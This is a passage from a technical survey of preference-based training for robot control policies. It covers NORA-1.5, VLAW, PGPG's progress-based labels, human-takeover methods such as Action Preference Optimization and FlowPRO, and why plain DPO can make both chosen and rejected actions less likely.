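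To strengthen this dependence, they run a point-tracking program on each demonstration to follow points in the scene over the next eight frames, then draw 16 of the paths on the current image. The policy has to output the actions that would produce these movements. The chosen chunk is the one the demonstrator performed. The rejected chunk is a demonstrator's chunk from another example in the same training batch, so the movement is competent but doesn't match the drawn paths.

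The examples are matched in twos, so that the chunk chosen under one image is rejected under the other, and vice versa. If the policy ignores its inputs and makes the first chunk more probable, the margin is $m$ on the first example and $-m$ on the second. The two losses then add up to at least $2\log 2$, their total before training, so the policy can reduce the loss only by using the image or the prompt.

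A working robot sees no drawn paths, so Chen and colleagues follow DPO with SFT on ordinary images and train the policy's internal representation to match that of the track-following model. On LIBERO, average success with OpenVLA rose from 76.3% to 79.4%. On CALVIN, where the robot attempts five tasks in a row, the average number completed rose from 3.87 to 4.02 with OpenVLA-OFT, but only from 3.31 to 3.34 with OpenVLA. The improvement was smaller without this matching on the LIBERO tasks where they tested it.

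The method needs no rollouts, reward formula or world model, but it doesn't target the policy's own errors. An action chunk from a different scene is usually easy to reject. The pairs only include much subtler mistakes by chance, such as a gripper closing a centimetre short of the handle.

### Robot time, computing time and prediction errors

Hung and colleagues' main argument for NORA-1.5 is that it uses computing time instead of robot time. Adding processors allows more proposed actions to be ranked, but it doesn't shorten the time a robot needs to try each one physically.

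Figures from *V-JEPA 2* suggest how much time this saves. To choose an action, a planner used the world model to compare 800 candidates in each of ten refinement steps. This took 16 seconds, or about 2 milliseconds per prediction. At that rate, scoring eight proposals for each of the 50,000 Galaxea frames would take about 13 minutes, plus the time the policy needs to generate them. If an arm needed ten seconds to carry out each of these 400,000 chunks and reset the scene, the same work would take 46 days. Much of the speed comes from predicting embeddings instead of pictures. Cosmos, a world model that generates video, took four minutes to compare a tenth as many candidates.

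They also propose using the evaluator to rank actions across all of Open X-Embodiment, which would produce a very large set of preferences from dozens of kinds of robot. But in their experiments, they applied DPO only after fine-tuning for a particular benchmark or arm. They warn that the world model would be a source of noise, and robots with different cameras would make this worse. As *V-JEPA 2* explains, the model receives no camera calibration and has to infer from a single image which way each action moves the gripper, so its predictions depend on where the camera is.

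Unusual actions are another source of error. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) reports that world models of this type predict unreliably when a planner samples actions unlike those in their training data, and that planning fails more often as the goal gets farther away. A trained policy's proposals should be less extreme than random samples, but the world model is still likely to be least accurate for strange proposals, which are often the ones that should be rejected.

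### VLAW: correcting the world model with real attempts

*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) deals with these errors by letting the robot make some real attempts and training the world model on the results. The paper argues that existing world models are too optimistic because their training data consist mostly of successful demonstrations. A model trained on few failed grasps tends to predict that grasps succeed.

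One test compared a video-generating world model's predictions with the real outcomes in 50 short recordings of a robot touching objects. The model was given the recorded actions and predicted what would happen. After fine-tuning only on expert demonstrations, it predicted success in 11 of the 20 interactions that had failed. Adding the policy's own rollouts to the training data reduced that number to 1, but the model then predicted failure in 4 of the 30 successful interactions, up from 2.

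Each round of VLAW has four steps:

1. The policy attempts each of five kinds of task 50 times on a real Franka arm, and a person records whether each attempt succeeded.
2. These rollouts, including the failures, update the world model.
3. The policy acts inside the world model, starting from real first frames, and produces 500 imagined attempts for each kind of task. A vision-language model watches the generated videos and accepts an attempt only if it gives more than 80% probability to success.
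4. SFT trains the policy on the successful attempts, both real and imagined.

The tasks, such as scooping peanuts into a bowl or wiping marks off a whiteboard, involve contact and materials that are hard to simulate. The policy is π₀.₅, a flow-matching VLA that Guo and colleagues first fine-tuned on 25 demonstrations of each kind of task. The table gives its average success over 250 trials.

| Training | After round 1 (%) | After round 2 (%) |
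|---|---|---|
| Filtered behaviour cloning on real attempts | 64.8 | 75.2 |
| VLAW, real and imagined attempts | 74.4 | 86.8 |

The policy started at 46.0%, so VLAW improved it by 40.8 points, although Guo and colleagues give 39.2 in their abstract. Real successes alone account for 29.2 points. The imagined attempts add another 11.6, which is more than three standard errors and so unlikely to be due to chance. With imagined attempts, the policy did about as well after 250 real rollouts as filtered behaviour cloning did after 500. The world model therefore saved roughly one round of work on the robot, but it did not replace real attempts. Performance on the circle-drawing task fell when Guo and colleagues left the real successes out of the policy's training.

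Unlike NORA-1.5, VLAW can also train the policy on states the demonstrator never visited. NORA-1.5's world model predicts only one chunk ahead from each recorded frame, so the policy never has to act from a state that its own actions produced. In VLAW, the policy chooses an action, the world model predicts the next image, and the policy acts again on that image, for up to 20 seconds. If the policy misses the scoop in the imagined scene, it has to continue from there, and if it then recovers and finishes the task, SFT trains it on the recovery too.

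Guo and colleagues train the policy with SFT rather than DPO because SFT is simple and stable for large flow-matching policies. They use failed attempts to improve the world model but train the policy only on successes, so no loss directly makes its mistakes less probable. Preference pairs would be easy to build from the same data, because the world model can start any number of attempts from the same first frame, and some will succeed while others fail. Whether DPO on these pairs would add to the 11.6 points is an open question.

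## PGPG: labelling a robot's attempts by their progress against a few demonstrations

In VLAW, a person had to record whether each real attempt succeeded. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (PGPG; Luu, Ton and colleagues, October 2026) instead labels a policy's rollouts by comparing the camera images with a few expert demonstrations of the same task. It needs no reward function or success check. PGPG can also score states that the policy reached on its own, which the action and subgoal scores in NORA-1.5 can't do.

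PGPG starts with a policy already trained with SFT. Luu and colleagues record its rollouts, compute a progress score for every time step, and cut the trajectories into segments. They rank pairs of segments by how much progress each contains and train the policy on the rankings. The two segments in a pair can come from different moments of different attempts, so they rarely start in the same state. When the starting states differ, the normalising term $Z(s)$ in the derivation of DPO doesn't cancel, so PGPG uses a related loss.

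### A loss for segments that start in different states

That loss is contrastive preference learning (CPL). DPO assumes that a labeller compares rewards, but *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the labeller compares advantages. An action's advantage is the value of taking it minus the value of the state the agent was in, where both values assume the best possible behaviour afterwards. A good action therefore has a higher advantage than a mistake, even if the mistake was made in an easier state.

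They illustrate the difference with a reward that arrives only at the goal. Two segments that stop short of the goal each have a total reward of zero, even if one moved towards the goal and the other away from it. A person would prefer the one that moved closer, and a labeller that compares advantages would choose the same one.

The change also removes $Z(s)$. The derivation of DPO gave the reward as $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z(s)$, and the second term is the value of the state. Subtracting it leaves the advantage:

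$$A^*(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

The same relation holds at every step of a longer task, so the advantages of a segment add up to a sum of log-ratios. For a chosen segment $\xi_w$ and a rejected segment $\xi_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPL}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\sum_{t\in\xi_w}\gamma^t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}-\sum_{t\in\xi_l}\gamma^t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\right]\right)$$

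where $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually 1 or slightly less, that gives later steps less weight. If both segments are one action long and start in the same state, this is the DPO loss. Apart from the discount, it is also the formula that Zhang and colleagues use for whole attempts in GRAPE. The difference lies in the labels, which in CPL have to make allowance for an easy start.

Such labels are hard to obtain. For their experiments, Hejna and colleagues trained an expert policy to 100% success on each task and used its estimate of the value $V^*$. If actions have predictable results and there is no discounting, the total advantage of a segment is

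$$\sum_{t\in\xi}A^*(s_t,a_t)=V^*(s_{\text{end}})-V^*(s_{\text{start}})+\sum_{t\in\xi}r_t$$

so when rewards arrive only at the end of the task, the label depends on how much the segment changed the value of the situation. In six simulated manipulation tasks, with one comparison for every two segments and no camera images, CPL outperformed a method that first learns a reward and then applies reinforcement learning in five of the six. But an expert policy of this kind already solves the task, so a robot developer who had one wouldn't need the preferences. PGPG replaces $V^*$ with progress along a demonstration.

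### Ordered coverage alignment

To measure progress, Luu and colleagues use ordered coverage alignment (ORCA), which treats every frame of a demonstration as a subgoal. They turn each image into an embedding with R3M, a pretrained visual encoder. Let $q_{t,j}$ be the degree to which the attempt at time $t$ matches frame $j$ of the demonstration. It is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows:

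$$q_{t,j}=\exp\!\big(-\lambda\,\lVert o_t-\tilde o_j\rVert\big)$$

The coverage $C_{t,j}$ estimates how likely it is that the attempt has passed through the first $j$ frames in the right order by time $t$. For a demonstration with $K$ frames, the recursion and the progress score $p_t$ are

$$C_{t,j}=\max\big\{C_{t-1,j},\;C_{t,j-1}\,q_{t,j}\big\},\qquad p_t=C_{t,K-1}\,q_{t,K}$$

The attempt covers frame $j$ if it had already covered it, or if it has covered the frames up to $j-1$ and now matches frame $j$. The recursion starts with $C_{t,0}=1$ and $C_{0,j}=0$.

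Suppose a demonstration has only three frames: the gripper at the mug's handle, the mug in the air, and the mug on the tray. The table shows an invented attempt in which the robot puts the mug on the tray at step 3 and drags it partly off at step 4.

| Step | Match with frames 1, 2 and 3 | Coverage of frame 1 | Coverage of frames 1–2 | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
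| 2 | 0.4, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.32 |

If the arm instead travels to the tray without the mug, it never matches the second frame well. Its coverage stays at 0.27, so even a match of 0.6 with the last frame gives progress of only 0.16. An arm that pauses for ten steps with the mug in the air loses no coverage, because the maximum carries it forward. The score can therefore compare a slow attempt with a fast demonstration.

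The progress score can fall, although Luu and colleagues describe it as never decreasing. The recursion guarantees only that coverage never decreases. The match with the last frame can fall, as it does at step 4. This is useful for training because an arm that undoes its own work gets a lower score.

### From progress to preference pairs

Scoring a segment by adding up its progress at each step favours segments from late in an attempt. For example, a segment in which the arm has nearly finished and then stands idle might have progress of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, which adds up to 2.4. A useful segment from the beginning of an attempt, where progress rises from 0 through 0.1 and 0.3 to 0.5, adds up to only 0.9. Training on this pair would teach the policy to stand still, because the idle segment has the higher score.

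Progress is a running total, and summing it counts the same early achievement again at every later step. Luu and colleagues instead use marginal progress, the change from one step to the next. Over a segment, these changes add up to the difference between the last score and the score just before the segment began:

$$R(\xi)=p_{\text{end}}-p_{\text{start}}$$

The idle segment now scores 0 and the early one 0.5, which reverses the order.

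This corrects the double counting and also suits the CPL loss, because it has nearly the same form as the label that Hejna and colleagues computed from an expert's values. The two labels can still disagree about a slow, careful insertion. Advantage compares an action with the best available one, so the insertion is not penalised if the arm does it well. But the images hardly change during an insertion, so PGPG may rank it below a quick movement across the table.

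Scoring against a single demonstration would also penalise other good methods. Luu and colleagues therefore score each segment against $M$ demonstrations and keep the highest score. Suppose one demonstrator lifts the mug by the handle and another by the rim. A clean grasp by the handle might score 0.5 against the first and 0.1 against the second, while a hesitant movement that resembles both scores 0.35 and 0.3. Averaging the scores would rank the hesitant movement above the clean grasp, but taking the maximum avoids this. In their tests, using the average instead of the maximum lowered the success rate from 96.7% to 90.7% on a lifting task and from 72.0% to 52.7% on a task of placing a nut on a rod.

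PGPG takes the maximum for each segment separately, so an attempt can follow one demonstrator at first and another later without losing credit. It uses the shortest demonstrations available as references, between 10 and 40 depending on the task. Most of the benefit comes from the first 10 to 20.

The last step is to discard any pair whose scores differ by less than a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the labels match the simulator's true rewards more often, but leaves fewer pairs. The trained policy did best at a threshold of 0.6. At 0.95 the labels were almost perfect, but success dropped sharply because so few pairs remained. Those pairs are probably also the least informative, because a gap that large usually requires one segment to contain nearly the whole task and the other almost none of it. The policy can't learn the difference between a fair grasp and a good one from such pairs.

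For the main experiments, Luu and colleagues sampled between 10,000 and 30,000 candidate pairs per task and tried thresholds of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. They used the highest threshold that left at least 1,000 pairs on the two easiest tasks and 5,000 on the others. This rule needs no true labels, so a developer could apply it to a new task.

### Results on Robomimic

The main tests use Robomimic, a set of five simulated tasks. In Lift, an arm raises a cube. In Can, it moves a drink can to another bin, and in Square, it places a square nut on a rod. In Transport, two arms pass a hammer between them. In Tool Hang, an arm assembles a hook and hangs a wrench on it.

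Luu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task until it succeeded in about 40% of attempts, then collected 500 rollouts. They kept only 40% of the original demonstrations, which left about 120 for most tasks and 80 for Tool Hang. The policies receive exact positions, and only the labelling uses camera images. Luu and colleagues tested diffusion and flow-matching policies and, like Wu and colleagues, replaced the log-ratios in the loss with differences in prediction error.

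PGPG had the highest average success. It outperformed filtered behaviour cloning, even though that method used the simulator's success check to select rollouts. SFT on the demonstrations and all the rollouts barely improved the policy and sometimes made it worse.

In the most direct test of the labels, Luu and colleagues compared PGPG with training under the same loss on pairs ranked by the benchmark's own reward function. On Lift, Can and Square, where this function rewards intermediate steps, PGPG did about as well, except with the flow-matching policy on Square. On Transport and Tool Hang, where the reward arrives only at the end, PGPG did better. Most segments of those tasks contain no reward, so comparing rewards can't rank them, as in the example from Hejna and colleagues. The result therefore shows that progress ranks segments better than a sparse reward does, but not that progress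 labels are better than accurate ones.

PGPG also beat DPPO, a version of PPO for diffusion policies. But Luu and colleagues limited DPPO to about the same number of rollouts as PGPG, and reinforcement learning of this kind normally uses far more. When Hejna and colleagues compared CPL with PPO, they allowed PPO 3.84 million additional steps in the simulator, and PPO still did not consistently do better than CPL. Both results support using preference training when attempts are limited, but DPPO might well overtake PGPG in a simulator with no limit on rollouts.

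### How much the demonstrations contribute

PGPG uses the demonstrations in two ways. It scores every segment against them, and it also includes them in the data from which it draws pairs, where a demonstrator's segment will often be the chosen one. To separate these uses, Luu and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations in the training data while keeping the number of scoring references fixed. All figures in the table are success rates in per cent for the diffusion policy.

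| Demonstrations in the training data | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before PGPG | 44.0 | 42.7 | 39.3 |
| 0 | 32.7 | 64.7 | 51.3 |
| 40 | 95.3 | 88.0 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 96.7 | 89.3 | 72.0 |

When the pairs contained only the policy's own rollouts, success rose by 22 points on Can and 12 on Square but fell by 11 on Lift. The full method raised success by 47 points on Can, 33 on Square and 53 on Lift. The policy's own rollouts therefore account for less than half of the improvement on Can and Square, and for none of it on Lift.

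Luu and colleagues do not explain the fall on Lift. One possible cause is a weakness that Hejna and colleagues describe in the loss, which can be equally low for a policy that favours actions absent from the data. Suppose a state has three possible actions and the pairs compare only the first two, each of which wins half the time. A policy that gives those two a probability of 0.5 each has the same loss as one that gives them 0.1 each and the third action 0.8. Hejna and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the rejected segment less weight, which makes the loss lower when the policy stays close to actions in the data. Demonstrations may have a similar effect, because they supply many good segments for training to make more probable.

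Collecting fewer rollouts lowered success less than recording fewer demonstrations. Cutting the rollouts from 500 to 125 lowered success from 96.7% to 92.3% on Lift and from 72.0% to 65.7% on Square, while cutting the demonstrations from 120 to 40 lowered it by 15 points on Square. Each figure comes from only three training runs, and the results on Square varied by several points between runs, but someone with limited time would probably do better to record more demonstrations than to collect more rollouts.

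### Other ways to score the same segments

Luu and colleagues also compared different sources of labels, keeping the rest of the method fixed. Dynamic time warping and optimal transport are older ways to match an attempt with a demonstration. Time warping stretches or compresses one sequence to fit the other, and temporal optimal transport finds the overall matching that minimises the total distance between their frames. CLIP and S3D are pretrained models that compare images or video with a written description of the task. The figures are success rates in per cent for the diffusion policy.

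| Source of the labels | Lift | Can | Square | Transport | Tool Hang | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered coverage, marginal (PGPG) | 96.7 | 89.3 | 72.0 | 58.7 | 56.0 | 74.5 |
| Ordered coverage, summed | 32.0 | 70.7 | 42.0 | 47.3 | 41.3 | 46.7 |
| Time warping, marginal | 80.0 | 78.0 | 62.7 | 38.7 | 31.3 | 58.1 |
| Time warping, summed | 90.7 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 45.3 | 30.0 | 61.7 |
| Optimal transport, marginal | 82.0 | 72.0 | 51.3 | 43.3 | 41.3 | 58.0 |
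| Optimal transport, summed | 20.7 | 58.7 | 62.7 | 36.7 | 32.0 | 42.2 |
| CLIP | 36.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 | 21.3 | 30.7 | 41.6 |
| S3D | 53.3 | 60.0 | 62.8 | 26.7 | 54.0 | 51.4 |
| Robometer | 38.7 | 85.3 | 40.0 | 28.0 | 31.3 | 44.7 |

The first two rows confirm that running totals are a bad basis for labels. Summing them left the Lift policy with a 32.0% success rate, lower than before training, while marginal scoring, which takes their differences, raised it to 96.7%. But when the score came from time warping, marginal scoring lowered success on three of the five tasks, so it helps only if the score measures how much of the task the arm has completed.

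*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) is the most interesting alternative to PGPG because it doesn't need demonstrations of the task. Liang and colleagues trained a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters on over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot. The model takes a video and an instruction and estimates progress and success at each frame. They also trained it to pick which of two videos shows the task done better. They built these comparisons without human labels by pairing demonstrations with failed attempts, with videos of other tasks, and with copies that run partly backwards so that the robot appears to undo its work.

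Robometer ranked attempts well in its developers' own tests, which measured how well its scores ordered failed, partly successful and successful attempts in scenes it had not seen. On a scale where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no better than chance, training on progress alone gave 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. The best rival model scored 0.50. When the developers used Robometer as the reward for reinforcement learning on a real arm, success on one task rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes.

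The poor results in PGPG are hard to reconcile with this. Liang and colleagues warn that Robometer may fail to account for past events in very long tasks, miss rare kinds of failure, and not detect an unstable grasp until its effects are visible. These weaknesses could explain the results on Transport and Tool Hang, but not on Lift, the simplest task.

Two differences between the experiments may matter more. First, Luu and colleagues appear to have used Robometer without adapting it, while PGPG had up to 40 demonstrations of the exact task. On another dataset of robot failures, fine-tuning raised Robometer's ranking score from 0.44 to 0.80. Second, marginal scoring uses only the first and last values of a segment, so if Luu and colleagues scored Robometer's output this way, an error in either value would directly affect the label. The comparison is good evidence that a few demonstrations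 are more useful than an unadapted general model, but a fine-tuned Robometer might do much better.

A small number of human judgements may be enough to adapt such a model. *CLIFT* (2026) warns that, without further training, vision-language models used to judge robots reward superficial progress and miss failures in execution. It therefore collects 100 human preferences between pairs of rollouts and trains a reward model to match them. That model then scores attempts at every task in all later rounds. PGPG doesn't need even these human labels, and it computes its scores about 31 times as fast as Robometer because it uses only an image encoder and a simple recursion.

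Success still depends heavily on the encoder. Replacing R3M with SigLIP2, a general vision-language encoder, reduced the success rate from 96.7% to 68.7% on Lift, from 89.3% to 58.0% on Can and from 72.0% to 42.7% on Square. A developer with a new robot and camera can't easily tell in advance which encoder will work.

### A larger policy with fewer demonstrations

Luu and colleagues then applied PGPG to GR00T N1.7, a pretrained VLA with 3 billion parameters and a flow-matching network for its actions. They used LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks that each combine two steps, such as putting a mug in the microwave and closing the door. They trained a single policy on all ten tasks, using five demonstrations and 20 rollouts per task. Of the 200 rollouts, 75 succeeded.

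They changed how they formed pairs. The two segments in a pair had to start at progress levels within 0.05 of each other, which prevents an unfair comparison between a fast and a slow stage of the task. They also lowered the threshold to 0.1 and gave the rejected segment a quarter of the weight of the chosen one. This left 47,878 pairs from only 250 trajectories, so many of the segments must overlap, and the data are much less varied than the same number of independent pairs would be.

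| Task | Before (%) | Filtered behaviour cloning (%) | PGPG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup and tomato sauce in the basket | 18.0 | 37.3 | 64.7 |
| Soup and cream cheese in the basket | 40.0 | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Book in the back of the caddy | 53.3 | 72.7 | 58.7 |
| Both moka pots on the stove | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Average of all ten tasks | 50.5 | 64.8 | 72.1 |

Filtered behaviour cloning again had access to the simulator's success check, but PGPG still did better by an average of 7.3 points and had the highest success rate on seven of the ten tasks. That lead varied by 3.6 points across three training runs, so its size is uncertain. The gain over the original policy is three times as large and much more certain.

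Neither method solved the task with two moka pots. None of the 20 rollouts for that task succeeded, so filtered behaviour cloning had no new examples to imitate. PGPG could still rank the failures by progress and compare them with the five demonstrations, but the policy did not learn enough from this to complete the task.

### One round, and tasks that require going back

All of these policy tests took place in simulation. Each used a single round of rollouts from the original policy, and Luu and colleagues did not label new attempts by the improved one. Repeating the process would be easy in principle because nobody has to judge the new rollouts, but there is no evidence yet that the gains would continue.

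Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) did run three rounds on a real robot in *PrefPI*, collecting 50 preference-labelled trajectories in each. The greatest height to which the robot lifted an object increased from 10.7 to 19.8 centimetres, enough to clear an obstacle. Their method trains a generative policy on the preferred trajectories and then exaggerates the difference between those trajectories and the policy's usual behaviour, so it doesn't test PGPG's loss. The results do suggest that repeated rounds can lead a policy to movements it rarely or never made at first.

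In real use, the labels could also be wrong when something blocks the camera's view. Luu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding depth or touch sensors. Short segments have a similar problem, because until the arm rises, a gripper that closed just short of a mug's handle looks much like one that is holding it. On Square, the success rate was 54.3% with segments of 100 steps, 71.3% with 150 and 72.0% with 200.

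Marginal progress is also unreliable for tasks that require the robot to go back, and better images would not fix this. The measure relies on good attempts moving more or less steadily towards the goal. If the arm has picked up the mug with a poor grip, the right action may be to put it down and grasp it again. The scene then looks less like the final frame, so progress falls, and PGPG may reject this segment in favour of one where the arm carries on with the poor grip. Training would then make a useful recovery less likely, even though such recoveries appear mainly in the policy's own attempts.

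## FlowPRO: human corrections, and how the plain preference loss fails on a robot

A person watching the robot can recognise a useful recovery that PGPG's progress score would penalise, and can take the controls to show a better action. Action Preference Optimization (June 2025) treats the actions just before a takeover as bad. In FlowPRO (June 2026), the operator also rewinds the robot to an earlier state and demonstrates what it should have done from there. In the FlowPRO experiments, plain DPO failed almost completely on a real robot, and an extra term in the loss prevented this failure.

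### A takeover as a label

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, have a person watch the robot work and take control whenever it gets into difficulty. Afterwards they sort the recorded actions by when they happened:

- The ten actions before each takeover count as bad.
- The person's corrections count as good.
- The policy's other actions also count as good, because the person saw no reason to step in.

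Nobody has to label anything separately, but the fixed window is crude. Xia and colleagues record their real-robot demonstrations at 20 actions per second, and at that rate ten actions last half a second. If a mug starts to slip a second before the person reacts, the action that caused the slip is still counted as good.

These labels don't form preference pairs. The person takes over in a state that the bad actions have already produced, so no state has both a good and a bad action. Xia and colleagues therefore adapt Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that needs only a good or bad label for each action. With $r_\theta(o,a)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid o)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid o)}$, training maximises the average of

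$$v(o,a)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(r_\theta(o,a)-z_0\big) & \text{if the action is good}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(z_0-r_\theta(o,a)\big) & \text{if the action is bad}\end{cases}$$

The baseline $z_0$ estimates the KL divergence between the policy and its reference. The objective increases as a good action's log-ratio rises above this baseline or a bad action's log-ratio falls below it.

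The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ address a problem with action tokens. Most of these experiments use OpenVLA, which outputs binned tokens. If bin 100 is correct, choosing bin 101 is almost harmless and choosing bin 200 sends the arm far off course, but the probability of bin 100 may be the same in both cases. Xia and colleagues therefore convert the policy's tokens back into a movement and measure its distance $l_i$ from the recorded one. They divide this by the total distance in the batch to get $w_i$, and set

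$$\lambda_D=1-e^{-\beta_D w_i},\qquad \lambda_U=e^{-\beta_U w_i}$$

Training gives more weight to good actions that are very different from what the policy would do, and to bad actions that are nearly the same as what it would do. The method doesn't penalise the gripper's token in bad actions, because the gripper is often in the right state even when the arm is in the wrong place.

Corrections are rare in the recordings, so each training batch has a fixed mix of 50% demonstrated actions, 25% corrections and 25% bad actions. After training, the updated policy runs on the robot again and becomes the reference for the next round.

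### What takeovers add to imitation

Xia and colleagues trained OpenVLA on four simulated tasks and collected 50 trajectories with takeovers for each. For three of the tasks, they then changed an object's position, the background or the texture of the blocks. For each altered scene, they retrained the model on 20 new trajectories with takeovers and 20 of the original demonstrations, then tested it in both the altered and the original scene. On a real arm, which had to fit a square piece over a stick, they used 20 trajectories with takeovers. The table shows average success rates in per cent. The real-arm column averages the normal scene and three altered ones.

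| Method | Four simulated tasks | Altered scenes | Original scenes after retraining | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before retraining | 40.5 | 21.3 | 39.3 | 31.3 |
| DAgger | 39.0 | 22.7 | 30.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with artificial bad actions | 37.0 | 14.0 | 33.3 | – |
| Trajectory-level pairs | 41.5 | 19.3 | 35.3 | 45.0 |
| KTO | 44.5 | 24.0 | 39.3 | – |
| Action Preference Optimization | 48.0 | 28.0 | 45.3 | 56.3 |

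(The paper gives KTO's first average as 43.5, but its four scores average 44.5.)

DAgger, which imitates the new trajectories along with the demonstrations, barely helped here. It also made the policy worse in the original scenes, which Xia and colleagues attribute to forgetting. The preference methods limit forgetting by penalising distance from the reference policy.

The evidence is strongest on the real arm, where Action Preference Optimization succeeded in 45 of 80 attempts and the original policy in 25, a difference of more than three standard errors. In simulation, every score is a multiple of 2%, which suggests 50 attempts per task. The difference between two four-task averages would then have a standard error of about 5 points, so the 7.5-point gain is only suggestive. The distance-based weights account for 3.5 points of that gain, nearly all from one task, in which the robot handles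 a coffee machine.

Xia and colleagues also ran the loop repeatedly, updating the policy after every 20 attempts. Success kept rising and the person had to take over less often, while a policy given only additional demonstrations improved more and more slowly.

### Rewinding to the state before the mistake

Wu and colleagues obtain the pairs that Xia and colleagues lack by taking the robot back to an earlier state. Their operator wears a virtual-reality headset and controls a robot with two arms. When a failure seems imminent, there are three steps:

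1. Rewind: the operator stops the policy, and the robot moves back to a point just before the mistake began. The operator chooses how far back to go. The movement that the robot had made since that point becomes the rejected trajectory.
2. Restore: the headset displays the camera image from that earlier moment, and the operator puts the objects back to match it.
3. Correct: the operator demonstrates the right movement from there by remote control, which gives the chosen trajectory.

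Both trajectories start from the same state, as far as the operator can restore it, so the normalising term $Z(s)$ cancels. The operator can also go back further for a mistake that took longer to develop, which a fixed window of ten actions doesn't allow. Because the operator stops the robot early, the robot can provide an example of failure for training without crashing.

As in ETO, the two halves of a pair come from different sources. Differences in style are probably a smaller problem here, because the policy first learned from remote-control demonstrations and should already move much like a human operator.

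### A pair at every failed state

The failed attempt and the correction can be compared cleanly only at the state where both start. If the arm heads for a point a centimetre short of the mug's handle while the correction goes to the handle, the two trajectories soon pass through different states. For the states on the failed path, the data then contains a bad action but no good action to compare it with.

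Wu and colleagues construct the missing action. Each action chunk has 50 steps and lasts one second. For a state $M$ on the failed trajectory, they first find the closest point $M'$ on the correction, using

$$d(M,M')=\lVert p_M-p_{M'}\rVert+0.5\,\angle(R_M,R_{M'})+0.2\,\lvert g_M-g_{M'}\rvert$$

where $p$ is the gripper's position, $R$ its orientation and $g$ how far it is open. They take the 50 steps of the correction that follow $M'$ and replace the first 35 with a smooth curve from the arm's actual position at $M$. The last 15 steps follow the correction exactly. The curve arrives in the correction's direction of travel but ignores the direction in which the arm was moving at $M$, since that was leading to the failure.

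This constructed chunk is the chosen action at $M$, and the 50 steps the robot took are the rejected action. The policy therefore learns to recover from states that its own mistakes produced. ETO's pairs and the demonstrator's frames in NORA-1.5 contain no such recoveries.

A constructed curve might pass through an obstacle, such as the wall of a socket. Wu and colleagues reduce this risk by not starting any curve in the last second before the operator intervened, when the robot is most likely to be touching something. The curves also usually span only a few millimetres to a centimetre. Wu and colleagues report no failed attempt that they could trace to an impossible curve.

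These precautions don't help when the failure has moved the object. If the arm has pushed the mug aside, the camera image at $M$ shows the mug in its new place. But the operator put it back before demonstrating, so the constructed movement leads to where the mug used to be. The method suits mistakes the operator catches before the scene changes much.

States in the corrections and the original demonstrations have a good action but no bad one. For these states, Wu and colleagues use the same action chunk as both chosen and rejected. The comparison then has no effect, and the rest of the loss trains the policy to imitate the chunk.

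In the first round, 80% of each batch comes from the new corrections and 20% from the original demonstrations. In later rounds, 70% comes from the newest corrections, 15% from those of earlier rounds and 15% from the demonstrations. The newest corrections get the most weight because they cover the current policy's mistakes. The older data help keep mistakes that training has already fixed from returning.

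### Why plain DPO can make both actions less likely

For the mug pair in the derivation of DPO, with $\beta=0.1$, log-ratios of +2 for the chosen behaviour and −3 for the rejected one gave a loss of 0.47. Log-ratios of −8 and −13 also differ by 5, so they give the same loss, but they make the policy about 3,000 times less likely than its reference to make the chosen movement. The lost probability has gone to movements that appear in neither half of the pair, and the data doesn't show whether those are safe or useful.

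Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this problem likelihood underdetermination. Researchers had often seen both probabilities fall in language models and had proposed several causes, such as the similarity of the two answers in a pair. Guo and colleagues argue that these explanations leave out the loss itself. Once the difference is large, the gradient almost disappears, so nothing pushes the chosen answer's probability back up.

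A flow-matching policy has a further weakness, because the easiest way to widen the margin between the rewards of the chosen and rejected chunks is to predict the rejected chunk very badly. A chunk's implicit reward rises as the policy's prediction error falls. That error has a minimum of zero but no maximum, so the chosen chunk's reward has an upper limit while the rejected chunk's reward can fall indefinitely. The two chunks often start from the same position and differ by only a centimetre or so, so the network's predictions for both are likely to get worse.

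Wu and colleagues observed this when they trained a policy with plain DPO. The implicit reward of the chosen actions dropped below zero and eventually fell to around −100. At their $\beta$ of 3.5, that means the policy's prediction error on those actions was about 57 higher than the reference's. The margin between chosen and rejected actions stayed positive throughout, so a developer who monitored only the margin would have missed the problem.

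### An anchor for both rewards

Guo and colleagues found the remedy by splitting the DPO loss into two parts. Consider two behaviours with implicit rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, and let $d=r_1-r_2$. If the labeller prefers the first with probability $p$, the average loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$$

Because $\log\sigma(d)-\log\sigma(-d)=d$, this equals

$$-\big(p-\tfrac12\big)\,d\;-\;\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(d)+\log\sigma(-d)\big]$$

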